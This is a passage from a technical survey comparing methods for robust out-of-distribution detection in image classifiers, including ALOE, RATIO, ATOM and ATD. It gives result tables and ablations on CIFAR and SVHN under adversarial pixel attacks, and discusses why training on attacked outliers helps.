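Unlike ALOE's test, theirs attacks only the OOD images and leaves the in-distribution images clean, so it measures the mailbox error but not the stop-sign error. The attack has an L2 radius of 1.0 and uses 100 steps with five restarts. They call the result worst-case AUROC and average it over six OOD sets, two of which are noise. The second column below excludes the noise sets.

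| Training | CIFAR-10, all six sets | CIFAR-10, four photograph sets | SVHN, all six sets | CIFAR-100, all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 8.7% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 57.4% | 53.6% | 51.1% | 29.9% |
| ACET | 81.9% | 76.7% | 96.0% | no usable network |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 84.3% | 79.2% | 97.5% | 54.5% |

When the evaluation attacks only the OOD inputs, attacking outliers during training matters more than attacking training images. On CIFAR-10, ACET beats adversarial training by 24 points, and RATIO adds only 2.4 points to ACET's score. Even that gain is uncertain, because the ACET network is a ResNet-18 and the RATIO network is a ResNet-50. On SVHN both are ResNet-18, so the comparison is fairer. The two methods tie there at about 99.8% on every photograph set, and RATIO leads because of smoothed noise, on which it scores 85.7%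 and ACET scores 76.8%.

The radius around the training images hardly affects RATIO's detection. Its CIFAR-10 score is 84.3% with a radius of 0.25, as in the table, and 83.6% with a radius of 0.5. By contrast, the score for adversarial training without outliers drops from 57.4% to 42.0% when the radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Augustin and colleagues recommend the smaller radius for RATIO on CIFAR-10 because it lowers accuracy on clean images less.

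The noise scores inflate the CIFAR-100 average. RATIO with a radius of 0.25 scores 97.5% on attacked uniform noise and 67.5% on smoothed noise, but only 28.9% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, where adversarial training without outliers scores 27.3%. On attacked ImageNet photographs, both methods score 31.3%. Training on attacked outliers therefore brings practically no benefit on this dataset when the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes, and the detector usually ranks these attacked images above familiar ones.

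### Robustness that carries over to classification

Attacking outliers also improves robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack, although it wasn't designed to do so. Augustin and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a random search that needs only the network's outputs. The attack radius is 0.5 for the three small-image datasets and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups full-size photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and frogs.

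| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 52.3% | no usable network | 28.8% | 6.2% |
| Adversarial training | 70.4% | 43.2% | 68.1% | 47.7% |
| RATIO | 73.3% | 45.6% | 68.4% | 49.2% |

(The adversarial training and RATIO networks here use the larger of their two radii.)

Although ACET doesn't attack labelled images during training, it correctly classifies more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary network classifies none of them correctly. RATIO beats adversarial training on all four datasets, though only by 0.3 points on SVHN. Its lead is larger under L-infinity attacks, which neither method trained on. With an attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RATIO has a robust accuracy of 37.7%, compared with 30.6% for adversarial training.

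Augustin and colleagues offer two explanations and don't separate them. One is that attacking outliers trains the network to ignore spurious features, faint patterns that affect its output without belonging to any class, and that it then ignores them in familiar images too. The other is that RATIO trains on more data. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so robustness on test images declines late in training. RATIO uses twice as many images per step, 128 labelled ones and 128 outliers, and encourages a constant output around each of them. Its robustness was highest at the end of training.

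Their comparison already allows for some of the overfitting. They chose when to stop training by robust accuracy on the test set, so they evaluate adversarial training at its best epoch rather than its last. But a network can also start overfitting before its accuracy peaks, so overfitting could still affect the comparison.

### Fragile features or more images

Outlier exposure trains on as many outliers as ACET but has a robust accuracy of zero, so extra images alone are not enough. The last two rows of the ALOE ablation give a closer comparison, because they use the same images and batch sizes and differ only in whether PGD attacks the outliers. With a budget of 1/255, attacking the outliers raised robust accuracy from 78.6% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 56.0% on CIFAR-100.

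In the same experiments, adversarial training without outliers scored 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and 54.6% on CIFAR-100. Adding clean outliers made the classifier less robust, and attacking those outliers mostly reversed this loss. It is unclear from ALOE whether attacked outliers improve on adversarial training alone, and these results also come from single runs.

A more specific version of the data explanation remains, which is that any additional attacked images may help. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) came close to testing this in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their method, out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT), attacks training images and outliers together, with a uniform target for the outliers. They describe RATIO as "practically identical" to OAT, but they aimed for a more robust classifier rather than a better detector. They also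 kept the total batch size and the number of training steps equal between OAT and the comparison network. In the CIFAR experiments with standard adversarial training, each OAT batch had 64 labelled images and 64 outliers, while each batch for the comparison network had 128 labelled images.

The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, first under 100 steps of PGD and then under AutoAttack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances errors on clean images against changes in the model's output when those images are slightly perturbed.

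| Dataset and training | PGD, no outliers | PGD, with outliers | AutoAttack, no outliers | AutoAttack, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 49.9% | 56.8% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.7% | 59.7% | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 24.7% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 30.2% | 34.2% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, standard adversarial | 48.8% | 59.0% | 48.3% | 53.8% |

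Attacked outliers helped in every case, even though they replaced half of the labelled images in each batch. But PGD overstates the gains. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 6.9 points under PGD but only 1.7 under AutoAttack. When Lee and colleagues raised the weight on the outlier loss from 1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.5% under PGD but fell from 52.7% to 51.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. They suggest that outliers contain few of the features that stronger attacks exploit.

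Their theory expresses the spurious-feature explanation as a mathematical model in which an image has one robust feature, which an attacker can hardly change, and many fragile ones, which a small perturbation can reverse. For a labelled image with y = ±1, the robust feature has mean y and each fragile feature has mean ηy. An outlier belongs to neither class, so its robust feature has mean zero, but its fragile features have mean ηq, where q = ±1 is a random sign. The classifier starts out relying only on the fragile features and is trained to assign each class a probability of one half on outliers.

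One step of training on an attacked outlier then goes as follows:

1. The fragile features push the classifier's output towards the class with sign q.
2. The attacker wants the output as far from one half as possible, so it moves each fragile feature a further λ in the same direction. The mean becomes (η + λ)q. (This λ is the size of the attack, not the loss weight.)
3. The output is now close to 0 or 1, so it misses the target by about q/2.
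4. The gradient for each fragile weight is the feature times the miss. Because q² = 1, it averages

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{fragile}}}\right]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta+\lambda)$$

This is positive whatever the sign of q, so gradient descent shrinks the fragile weights towards zero. The gradient for the robust weight is about zero at first, but it rises to λ/2 once the classifier starts using the robust feature, because the attacker then moves that feature too. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the gradient is 0.375 for a fragile weight and 0.125 for the robust one, so the fragile weights shrink three times as fast. Because the robust weight also shrinks, the method still needs labelled images to build it up.

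The model depends on the assumption that outliers share fragile features with the training images. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations learned on paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled ImageNet classifiers. They also tried outliers that have little in common with CIFAR-10. House numbers, Simpsons characters and product photographs all raised robust accuracy, by about 3 points under PGD and 0.6 to 1.1 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. I doubt that Simpsons characters can teach a classifier much about cats and trucks, so I think these gains are good evidence for shared fragile features, although they are small against the stronger attack.

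The equal batch size doesn't completely rule out the data explanation. Both networks see the same number of images per step, but the OAT network sees a greater variety because it trains on a million outliers in addition to the 50,000 CIFAR images. The outliers weren't examples of the ten classes, since Lee and colleagues had trained a separate classifier to pick the web images that most clearly fell outside CIFAR-10.

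Lee and colleagues made two further comparisons related to variety. CutMix, which creates new training images by pasting patches of one into another, raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, about half as much as outliers did. Outliers still helped after the team added many web images of the ten classes, labeled by another network. The team had expected the benefit to fade, since such images also train the network to ignore fragile features. They think the outliers may have offset errors in the labels.

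Later work varied the labels instead of the number of images. In *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, Lee and Lee (2022) adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a second dataset. They gave its images either their true labels, through a separate output layer, or the uniform target. If the benefit came from learning more about images in general, true labels should work at least as well as the uniform target, because they carry more information.

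| Second dataset | True labels | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet | 50.3% | 49.8% |

These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack. The uniform target did better with three of the four datasets. Lee and Lee explain that true labels also train the network to recognise things irrelevant to CIFAR-10, such as the shapes of digits, whereas a uniform target only discourages the use of fragile features. True labels did better with ImageNet, whose classes overlap more with CIFAR-10's. Their own method uses true labels for the images that most resemble the main dataset and the uniform target for the rest.

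On balance, the evidence favours the spurious-feature explanation, though additional data probably helps too. The differences supporting this view are mostly one or two points, and one result fits it poorly. On Restricted ImageNet, ACET's robust accuracy was just 6.2%, even though the outliers were photographs from the remaining ImageNet classes, which should share many fragile features with the training images. The inner attack on outliers used only ten steps there, so it may have been too weak.

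### Variants from 2025

*HALO* (2025) attacks both the training images and a set of outliers during training. It includes a two-dimensional toy problem that fills the gap in ALOE's ablation. Ordinary training with outliers separates the clean points perfectly, but small perturbations move some of them across both the classification boundary and the detection boundary. Attacking only the training points or only the outliers leaves a weakness, and only the model trained on both attacks resists every allowed perturbation in both classification and detection. Attacking outliers therefore does not replace attacking training images in the toy problem, which agrees with ACET's incomplete protection on real images. *RODEO* (2025) also uses outliers, but generates them instead of collecting them.

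*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* uses no outliers at all. Its method, SaGD, attacks only the training images, so it belongs with adversarial training rather than with adversarial outlier exposure. It replaces the confidence score with a distance: the detector rejects an input that lies far from its nearest training images in the network's internal representation. Training has three main parts:

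- **Geometry.** The network maps each image onto a sphere and into a hyperbolic space, a curved space suited to hierarchies, and the loss draws images of the same class together in both.
- **Attack.** An attack called Jitter rescales the logits, adds random noise to the output, and pushes the result away from the correct label.
- **Weight updates.** Before each update, the optimiser looks for nearby weights with a higher loss and uses the gradient there, which favours solutions where the loss is flat.

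Attacking the training images improves detection much more than the flatness step does. On CIFAR-10, averaged over clean inputs and five attacks at 8/255, the full method has an AUROC of 94.8% and an FPR of 27.7%. Removing the flatness step changes these to 94.5% and 32.4%, while removing the attack on training images changes them to 80.4% and 73.4%.

The method's performance also depends on which attack it trains on. When PGD replaced Jitter, average AUROC fell to 71.7% and AUROC on clean inputs to 60.3%. ALOE and RATIO both train successfully with PGD, so the failure probably comes from combining PGD with SaGD's unusual loss.

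SaGD outperformed two methods that do use outliers. On CIFAR-10, ATOM averaged 79.1% AUROC, and ATD, which trains a separate discriminator on attacked versions of both training images and outliers, averaged 87.4%. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 87.6% for SaGD, 80.1% for ATOM and 77.4% for ATD. There are two reasons to doubt that these results show outliers are unnecessary.

The comparison used photographs of food as the training outliers for ATOM and ATD. Chen and colleagues had trained ATOM with 80 Million Tiny Images, a far more varied collection. A method that learns from outliers is likely to perform worse when all of them show food.

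The attacks may also have been ineffective against SaGD's detector. All five were designed to change a classifier's label, whereas SaGD's detector thresholds a distance. On CIFAR-100, SaGD wrongly accepts 50.9% of OOD images without an attack and slightly fewer under four of the five attacks, including 48.3% under PGD. An effective attack on the detector would raise that number. SaGD's scores are therefore not comparable with ALOE's and RATIO's results under attack, which come from attacks on the confidence score those detectors use.

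## Reject classes and in/out discriminators

ALOE and RATIO use confidence to measure familiarity, but confidence also falls when a familiar image is ambiguous. A blurry pet photo might get 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would reject it even though it belongs to a known class. Two other designs measure familiarity separately, either by giving the classifier an extra class for "none of these" or by using a second network with a single output, called a discriminator, to estimate whether an input is in-distribution.

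### An extra class for outliers

ATOM gives the classifier K+1 outputs and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log p_{K+1}(x'+\delta)\right]$$

Chen and colleagues keep the labelled images clean and set λ to 1. The detector rejects an input when $p_{K+1}$ reaches a threshold γ. Otherwise, it labels the input with the most probable of the first K classes. The blurry pet can now get 0.49 for "cat", 0.49 for "dog" and 0.02 for the reject class, so the detector accepts it.

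To get an OOD image accepted, an attacker only has to push $p_{K+1}$ below the threshold, whichever classes gain the probability. A uniform target is more restrictive, because the attacker has to concentrate the probability on one class. The reject class has an advantage during training, though. Its loss, $-\log p_{K+1}$, rises exactly when the detector's score falls, so the inner attack cannot end at a point that the detector would have rejected anyway, as it can with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. The weight update is also strongest where the network is most wrong, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the reject logit has size $1-p_{K+1}$. This is 0.99 when the attack has pushed the reject probability down to 0.01.

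Adding a reject class doesn't seem to lower accuracy on clean images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, ATOM's accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training and 91.5% for ACET trained on the same outlier collection. On CIFAR-100, ATOM and ordinary training tied at about 75%, and ACET was 0.6 points lower. One possible reason is that the outlier loss is near zero once $p_{K+1}$ is close to 1, whatever the proportions among the other K classes, whereas a uniform target forces those K probabilities to be equal. These results are from single runs, and ATOM also selects its outliers differently from ACET.

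Background classes have a long history in machine learning. Boult argues in *Learning and the Unknown* that they are not sufficient for handling unknown inputs. Rejecting uncertain inputs isn't sufficient either, he argues, because a network can be confident about an unknown input. A reject class also lacks the common appearance that images in an ordinary class share, so the network can only learn what the training outliers look like.

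### ROWL

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues combined background classes with attacks on both the training images and the outliers. Chen and colleagues call the method ROWL, for robust open-world deep learning. Each image contributes its clean loss and its loss after a PGD attack:

$$\tilde{\ell}(x,y)=\alpha\,\ell(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\tilde{x},y)$$

$\tilde{x}$ is the attacked copy of x. The total loss is a weighted average of this quantity over labelled images, with their usual labels, and over outliers, with a background class as the label. Each outlier dataset gets its own background class and supplies 5,000 images, the same number as each CIFAR-10 class, to keep the classes balanced.

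In the evaluation, the attacker chose a random CIFAR-10 class for each OOD image and tried to make the network assign the image to that class, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the attacker's success rate. VOC12 contains photographs of everyday objects.

| Training outliers | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
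| MNIST digits | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| All four sets | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

A few thousand outliers can help a lot, but the benefit depends on where they come from. Training on internet photographs stops almost all attacks that start from such photographs, but it gives little protection against attacks that start from ImageNet and none against those from VOC12. The network trained on them probably learned to recognise something particular to that collection. Training on ImageNet outliers gives broader protection. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1% with one outlier set and 3.1% with all four.

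These success rates understate how many attacked images the detector would accept. If an image ends up in a CIFAR-10 class other than the chosen one, the attack counts as a failure, even though the detector has accepted an OOD image.

In the ATOM experiments on CIFAR-10, ROWL accepted 25.03% of clean OOD images and 99.98% of attacked ones. Chen and colleagues kept the rule that the background class should be as large as the others, so ROWL had 5,000 outliers for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, while ATOM drew 100,000 for each epoch. The version of ATOM with randomly chosen outliers also has a reject class, and it accepted 44.31% of attacked images. The shortage of outliers is therefore a more likely cause of ROWL's failure than the reject class. Unlike ATOM, ROWL also attacks the labelled images, but so do ALOE and RATIO, which don't fail in this way.

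ROWL's AUROC under attack is much higher than that of plain outlier exposure (49.49% vs. 0.34%) because of how it scores inputs. It gives each input a score of 0 or 1, depending on whether the background class ranks first. With only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of the share of in-distribution inputs accepted and the share of OOD inputs rejected. ROWL accepted 98.96% of the former and rejected 0.02% of the latter, so its AUROC is close to the 50% that a detector would get by accepting everything.

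### A separate discriminator

A discriminator has one output, D, which training pushes towards 1 on in-distribution images and towards 0 on outliers. The second network in ProoD, which estimates p(in | x), is an example. The attacker has to raise a single number to get an OOD image accepted, much as with a reject class. Unlike with a reject class, the label comes from another network, or at least another output layer.

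The choice between a reject class and a separate discriminator matters if the attacker also wants a particular label. In a classifier with K+1 outputs, raising the probability of "stop sign" to 0.9 on an image of a mailbox also evades rejection, because it leaves at most 0.1 for the reject class. If the discriminator is separate, the same perturbation must both produce that label and raise the discriminator's in-distribution score.

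*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, by Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), is the most detailed study of a discriminator trained on attacked outliers. They found that most earlier defences did worse than chance when an 8/255 attack targeted the detector on both in-distribution and OOD images, and they proposed the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD).

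ATD builds on OpenGAN, which uses the trained discriminator from a generative adversarial network (GAN) as its detector. In a GAN, a generator learns to turn random noise into fake examples that fool the discriminator, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GAN training is unstable, so OpenGAN uses a validation set of OOD images to choose the best discriminator from the whole training run.

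### How ATD works

ATD has three networks:

- **The feature extractor, f,** is a CIFAR classifier without its last layer, so it turns an image into a list of features. It comes from helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a form of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy than the standard one. ATD does not train it further.
- **The generator, G,** turns random noise z into fake features. It never makes an image.
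- **The discriminator, D,** receives real or fake features and returns a number between 0 and 1.

The objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\log\min_{x^*}D(f(x^*))\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\log\bigl(1-\max_{x^*}D(f(x^*))\bigr)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\bigl(1-D(G(z))\bigr)$$

where $x^*$ is any image within the L-infinity budget of x. One training step works as follows:

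1. Run PGD on the pixels of each in-distribution image to lower the discriminator's output.
2. Run PGD on the pixels of each real outlier to raise it.
3. Generate fake features from random noise and leave them as they are.
4. Update the discriminator to raise the objective and the generator to lower it.

The weight α divides the OOD side of the objective between real outliers and generated features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set it to 0.5, so the real outliers and the generated features each count half as much as the in-distribution images. They trained for 20 epochs with food photographs as the outliers and used SVHN to choose the best discriminator.

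The generator produces features instead of images because an image generator would learn too little. Attacks on the in-distribution images make the discriminator's task hard, so an image generator can fool it easily without producing varied examples. Features have far fewer dimensions than images, which makes them easier to generate and classify.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues give two reasons for not attacking the generated features. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so its output is already adversarial. The generator also changes throughout training, and they suspect that the discriminator could not learn the task if the features were attacked as well. There is also a practical obstacle, because an attack budget of 8/255 limits changes to pixels, which generated features don't have.

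### When robustness on the two sides conflicts

The paper illustrates these choices with points in a plane. The in-distribution points form several rectangular groups, the real outliers lie on one side of them, and the training procedure scatters new generated points over the whole plane in every epoch. A small network learns to separate in-distribution points from the rest, with an attack radius of 1.

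When trained without attacks, the network learns a boundary that closely follows the in-distribution groups. Training on attacked in-distribution points moves the boundary outwards and leaves a safety margin around them, which is narrower on the side with the real outliers. Attacking only those outliers moves the boundary on that side inwards, which protects slightly better against perturbed outliers but leaves the in-distribution points more exposed. Attacking only the generated points gives no comparable protection. When the network trains on both attacked in-distribution points and attacked real outliers, as in ATD, the boundary mostly moves outwards where no outliers block it.

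Robustness on in-distribution inputs can therefore conflict with robustness on outliers, because both require distance from the same boundary. Suppose an in-distribution point and an outlier are 1.5 apart, and an attacker can move either by 1. To withstand both attacks, the boundary would have to be more than 1 away from each point, which is impossible when they are only 1.5 apart. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that α needs careful selection, since a high weight on attacked outliers can weaken robustness on in-distribution inputs.

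This geometry probably exaggerates the conflict for images. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, so their 8/255 neighbourhoods do not overlap. In principle, a decision boundary could separate them. If the conflict persists on real images, it more likely comes from the limits of what a network learns from a finite training set.

### ATD's scores

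The table gives AUROC, averaged over eight OOD test sets that include handwritten digits, scenes, birds and flowers. The attacks target the discriminator with 100 PGD steps.

| Inputs under attack | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 4/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 94.3% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| In-distribution only | 91.5% | 83.7% | 81.8% | 73.4% |
| OOD only | 91.9% | 86.2% | 81.7% | 73.9% |
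| Both | 88.3% | 69.3% | 74.2% | 55.3% |

ATD withstands one-sided attacks fairly well, but when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are attacked at 8/255, it does only a little better than chance on CIFAR-100. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider the one-sided tests more realistic because attacking both sides effectively doubles the perturbation budget.

The averages also combine very different scores across test sets. When both in-distribution and OOD images are attacked at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 detector scores 90.2% on MNIST digits but 38.0% on CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-100 detector scores 57.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 13.8% when both sets are attacked. ATD is therefore not robust when OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and the CIFAR-100 detector can barely detect such inputs even without an attack.

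ATD's scores are unlikely to come from a failed attack. AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 score for two-sided attacks only from 69.3% to 68.8%. ATD scored at least 86.5% on perturbations made against seven other detectors, so attacks that use its own gradients are much stronger than transferred ones. If those gradients were useless to an attacker, transferred attacks would often do better.

Attacks on the classifier and on the detector were also largely separate. An attack meant to change the labels of CIFAR-10 test images reduced accuracy to 62.2% but left detection AUROC at 91.8%. An attack on the detector reduced AUROC to 83.7% but left accuracy at 84.7%. The paper does not report an attack on both, which an attacker would use to get an out-of-distribution image accepted as in-distribution and assigned a chosen label.

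It isn't clear that ATD's discriminator is itself better than ATOM's reject class. When only OOD images were attacked, ATD scored far higher than ATOM on CIFAR-10 (86.2% against 44.7%) but only slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (73.9% against 72.8%). ATD also scores much higher on both datasets when in-distribution images are attacked, but ATOM isn't trained for that. Because ATD also differs from ATOM in its robust extractor and generator, even the CIFAR-10 gap can't be attributed to the discriminator alone.

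### How much the pretrained extractor contributes

The ablation on CIFAR-10 varies the extractor and the attacks. Without an extractor, the discriminator works on pixels and the generator makes whole images. The attacks at test time have a budget of 8/255.

| Extractor | Attacked in training | Clean AUROC | AUROC, both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | real images and outliers | 70.6% | 2.9% |
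| None | real images, outliers and generated images | 91.6% | 54.6% |
| None | real images and outliers | 92.3% | 56.0% |
| HAT | nothing | 94.7% | 51.1% |
| HAT | real images and outliers | 94.3% | 69.3% |

The discriminator fails with an ordinary extractor. A small change in the pixels can change that extractor's features a lot, so attacked in-distribution images and attacked outliers can end up with similar features. The discriminator receives only the features, so it cannot tell these images apart. Even its clean AUROC drops to 70.6%, presumably because it was trained on features it could not separate.

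The robust extractor isn't enough by itself either. Using the HAT classifier directly as a detector, with the best of four standard scoring rules, gave 41.5% when both in- and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked. Adding a discriminator trained on clean data raised this to 51.1%, and training it on attacked data raised it to 69.3%. ATD's additions to HAT therefore account for about 28 points, most of them from training on attacked data.

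Removing the extractor lowers the score by 13 points, but this overstates the value of pretraining. The version without an extractor also has to generate images, which is harder, and its small discriminator has to learn about images from scratch. It still scores 56.0% without using any class labels, so much of the robustness is available without HAT. Pretraining the extractor takes about nine hours on one graphics card, compared with five for ATD.

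*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) found that adversarial training creates a trade-off between OOD detection and robustness, because robust features separate in-distribution from OOD inputs less well. ATD's clean scores are consistent with this. OpenGAN, which uses ordinary features, scored 97.1% on clean CIFAR-10 and 95.8% on CIFAR-100, while ATD scored 94.3% and 87.7%. The ablation suggests that the loss comes from the features, since attacking the discriminator's training data lowered clean AUROC by only 0.4 points. However, OpenGAN's scores may be somewhat too high because it runs its network in training mode, where each test image's score depends partly on the other images in its batch.

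The ablation doesn't isolate the generator's contribution. Every version in the table has a generator and real outliers, and every result uses α = 0.5. Setting α to 1 would have removed the generated features from the objective, and setting it to 0 would have removed the real outliers. Without those two runs, it remains possible that a robust extractor and attacked photographs of food would do as well without a generator.

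## Choosing which outliers to train on

After a few epochs of training, a classifier with a reject class rejects most of the images in a large outlier collection. Chen and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with random outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. At epoch 30, they drew 400,000 images from the collection and recorded the probability the network gave the reject class for each one. Most of these probabilities were close to 1, and the share close to 1 grew as training continued.

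Outliers that the network already rejects confidently barely change it. An outlier's gradient on the reject logit has size $1-p_{K+1}$, where $p_{K+1}$ is its reject probability, so an outlier with a reject probability of 0.999 contributes 0.001 and one with a reject probability of 0.5 contributes 0.5. In a batch with 127 of the first kind and one of the second, the one hard outlier contributes about four times as much as the other 127 together. If all 128 had a reject probability of 0.5, the average gradient would be about 100 times larger.

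Attacking the outliers makes some of them useful again, because a perturbation can push a score of 0.999 down to 0.3. But the attack can change each colour value by only a few brightness levels, so an attacked picture of gravel still looks like gravel. Outlier mining changes which images enter the batch, for example by replacing the gravel with a horse-drawn cart that the network partly mistakes for a truck. The attack then starts from the mined images and searches nearby.

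The idea is older than OOD detection. Chen and colleagues trace it to a 1995 thesis on face detection, which built up a set of background images by adding those that the detector mistook for faces.

### The ATOM algorithm

ATOM stands for adversarial training with informative outlier mining. For the CIFAR datasets, each epoch runs as follows:

1. Draw N = 400,000 images at random from the auxiliary outlier set.
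2. Run the current network on all of them, without an attack, and record each image's reject probability.
3. Sort the images from the lowest reject probability to the highest, so that the hardest come first.
4. Skip the first qN images and keep the next n = 100,000.
5. Train for one epoch on the labelled images and the kept outliers. Each batch has 64 labelled images and 128 outliers, and PGD attacks half of the outliers with five steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
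6. Go back to step 1 with the updated network.

For CIFAR-10, q is 0.125, so qN is 50,000 and ATOM skips positions 1 to 50,000. It keeps positions 50,001 to 150,000 and drops the remaining 250,000, which are the easiest. The largest possible q is 0.75, which keeps only the easiest quarter. Because n is twice the number of labelled images and each batch has twice as many outliers as labelled images, training uses each kept outlier about once before the next selection.

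ATOM repeats the selection because an outlier that is hard in one epoch may be easy a few epochs later. Scoring requires only a forward pass, so it adds little to the running time.

However, ATOM scores clean images, so it can pass over an image that the classifier easily detects as an outlier but would score as in-distribution after a small perturbation. Ranking the candidates by their scores after an attack would catch these images, but PGD would then have to run on 400,000 images per epoch instead of 50,000.

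### Mining and attacking do different jobs

Chen and colleagues removed each component in turn. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, averaged over six test sets. The test-time attack changes only the OOD images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only, random outliers | 2.65% | 44.31% | 51.50% | 70.33% |
| Mining only, no attack | 1.87% | 99.90% | 36.94% | 99.97% |
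| Both (ATOM) | 1.69% | 20.55% | 32.30% | 38.72% |

Mining without an attack gives no more robustness than plain outlier exposure, because even the hardest outliers in the collection are unperturbed photographs. It does help on clean inputs, cutting the FPR on CIFAR-100 by almost 15 points. When training includes the attack, mining also halves the FPR under attack on CIFAR-10 and nearly halves it on CIFAR-100.

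The averages combine very different results from the six test sets. Two of the sets come from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. One has random 32-by-32 crops, and the other has whole photographs shrunk to that size. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 ATOM network accepts 0.38% of the crops and 52.76% of the shrunken photographs. It does about as badly on iSUN, another scene collection, as on the shrunken LSUN photographs, but it accepts only 6.96% of attacked scenes from Places365. All four sets show scenes, so the way the images were prepared seems to matter more than their subject, although Chen and colleagues don't investigate this.

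The six test sets contain textures, scenes and house numbers, none of which closely resemble the CIFAR classes. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports excellent results for the mining-only version on such far OOD inputs. But its authors knew of no newer method that had consistently beaten plain outlier exposure across varied test sets that include near OOD inputs.

### Why ATOM skips the hardest outliers

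If hard outliers are the useful ones, the best choice should be q = 0, which keeps the hardest 100,000. This is true for SVHN but not for the CIFAR datasets, as the FPR at 95% TPR shows:

| q | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 7.02% | 2.24% | 36.80% | 44.38% | 68.32% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 39.61% | 1.69% | 20.55% | 26.91% | 34.66% |
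| 0.25 | 1.36% | 52.39% | 2.34% | 24.93% | 32.43% | 40.37% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 59.72% | 4.03% | 22.39% | 32.30% | 38.72% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 66.20% | 5.35% | 21.87% | 38.56% | 62.66% |

The difference comes from what the collection contains. Chen and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but near-duplicates and other pictures of the same classes remained. A remaining photograph of a cat is a very hard outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and training the network to reject it conflicts with training it to recognise the labelled cats. The collection contains few house numbers, so nearly all of the hardest outliers for an SVHN classifier are truly out-of-distribution.

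Mining makes this contamination worse. If 2% of the collection shows one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a random selection of 100,000 outliers would include about 2,000 such images. A draw of 400,000 would include about 8,000, and if they all rank among the hardest quarter, q = 0 selects every one. The share of mislabelled outliers then rises from 2% to 8%. Skipping the first 50,000 positions would remove the ones ranked there, along with some genuine outliers that score as equally hard.

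Chen and colleagues chose q on 10,000 held-out images from Tiny Images, using the average FPR over clean images and three kinds of attack. This avoids tuning on the test sets, but it selects q only roughly. For CIFAR-100, q = 0.5 beat q = 0.25 by about two points on that average, but q = 0.125 did better than either on the test sets, with or without the PGD attack.

The CIFAR-10 column is also hard to reconcile with the argument for mining. With q = 0.75, ATOM trains on only the easiest quarter of each draw. If easy outliers contributed nothing, this setting should have been the worst, yet its attacked FPR is 21.87%, about the same as with the chosen q and half that of random selection. Its attacked AUROC is 93.4%, higher than the 88.9% for q = 0.125.

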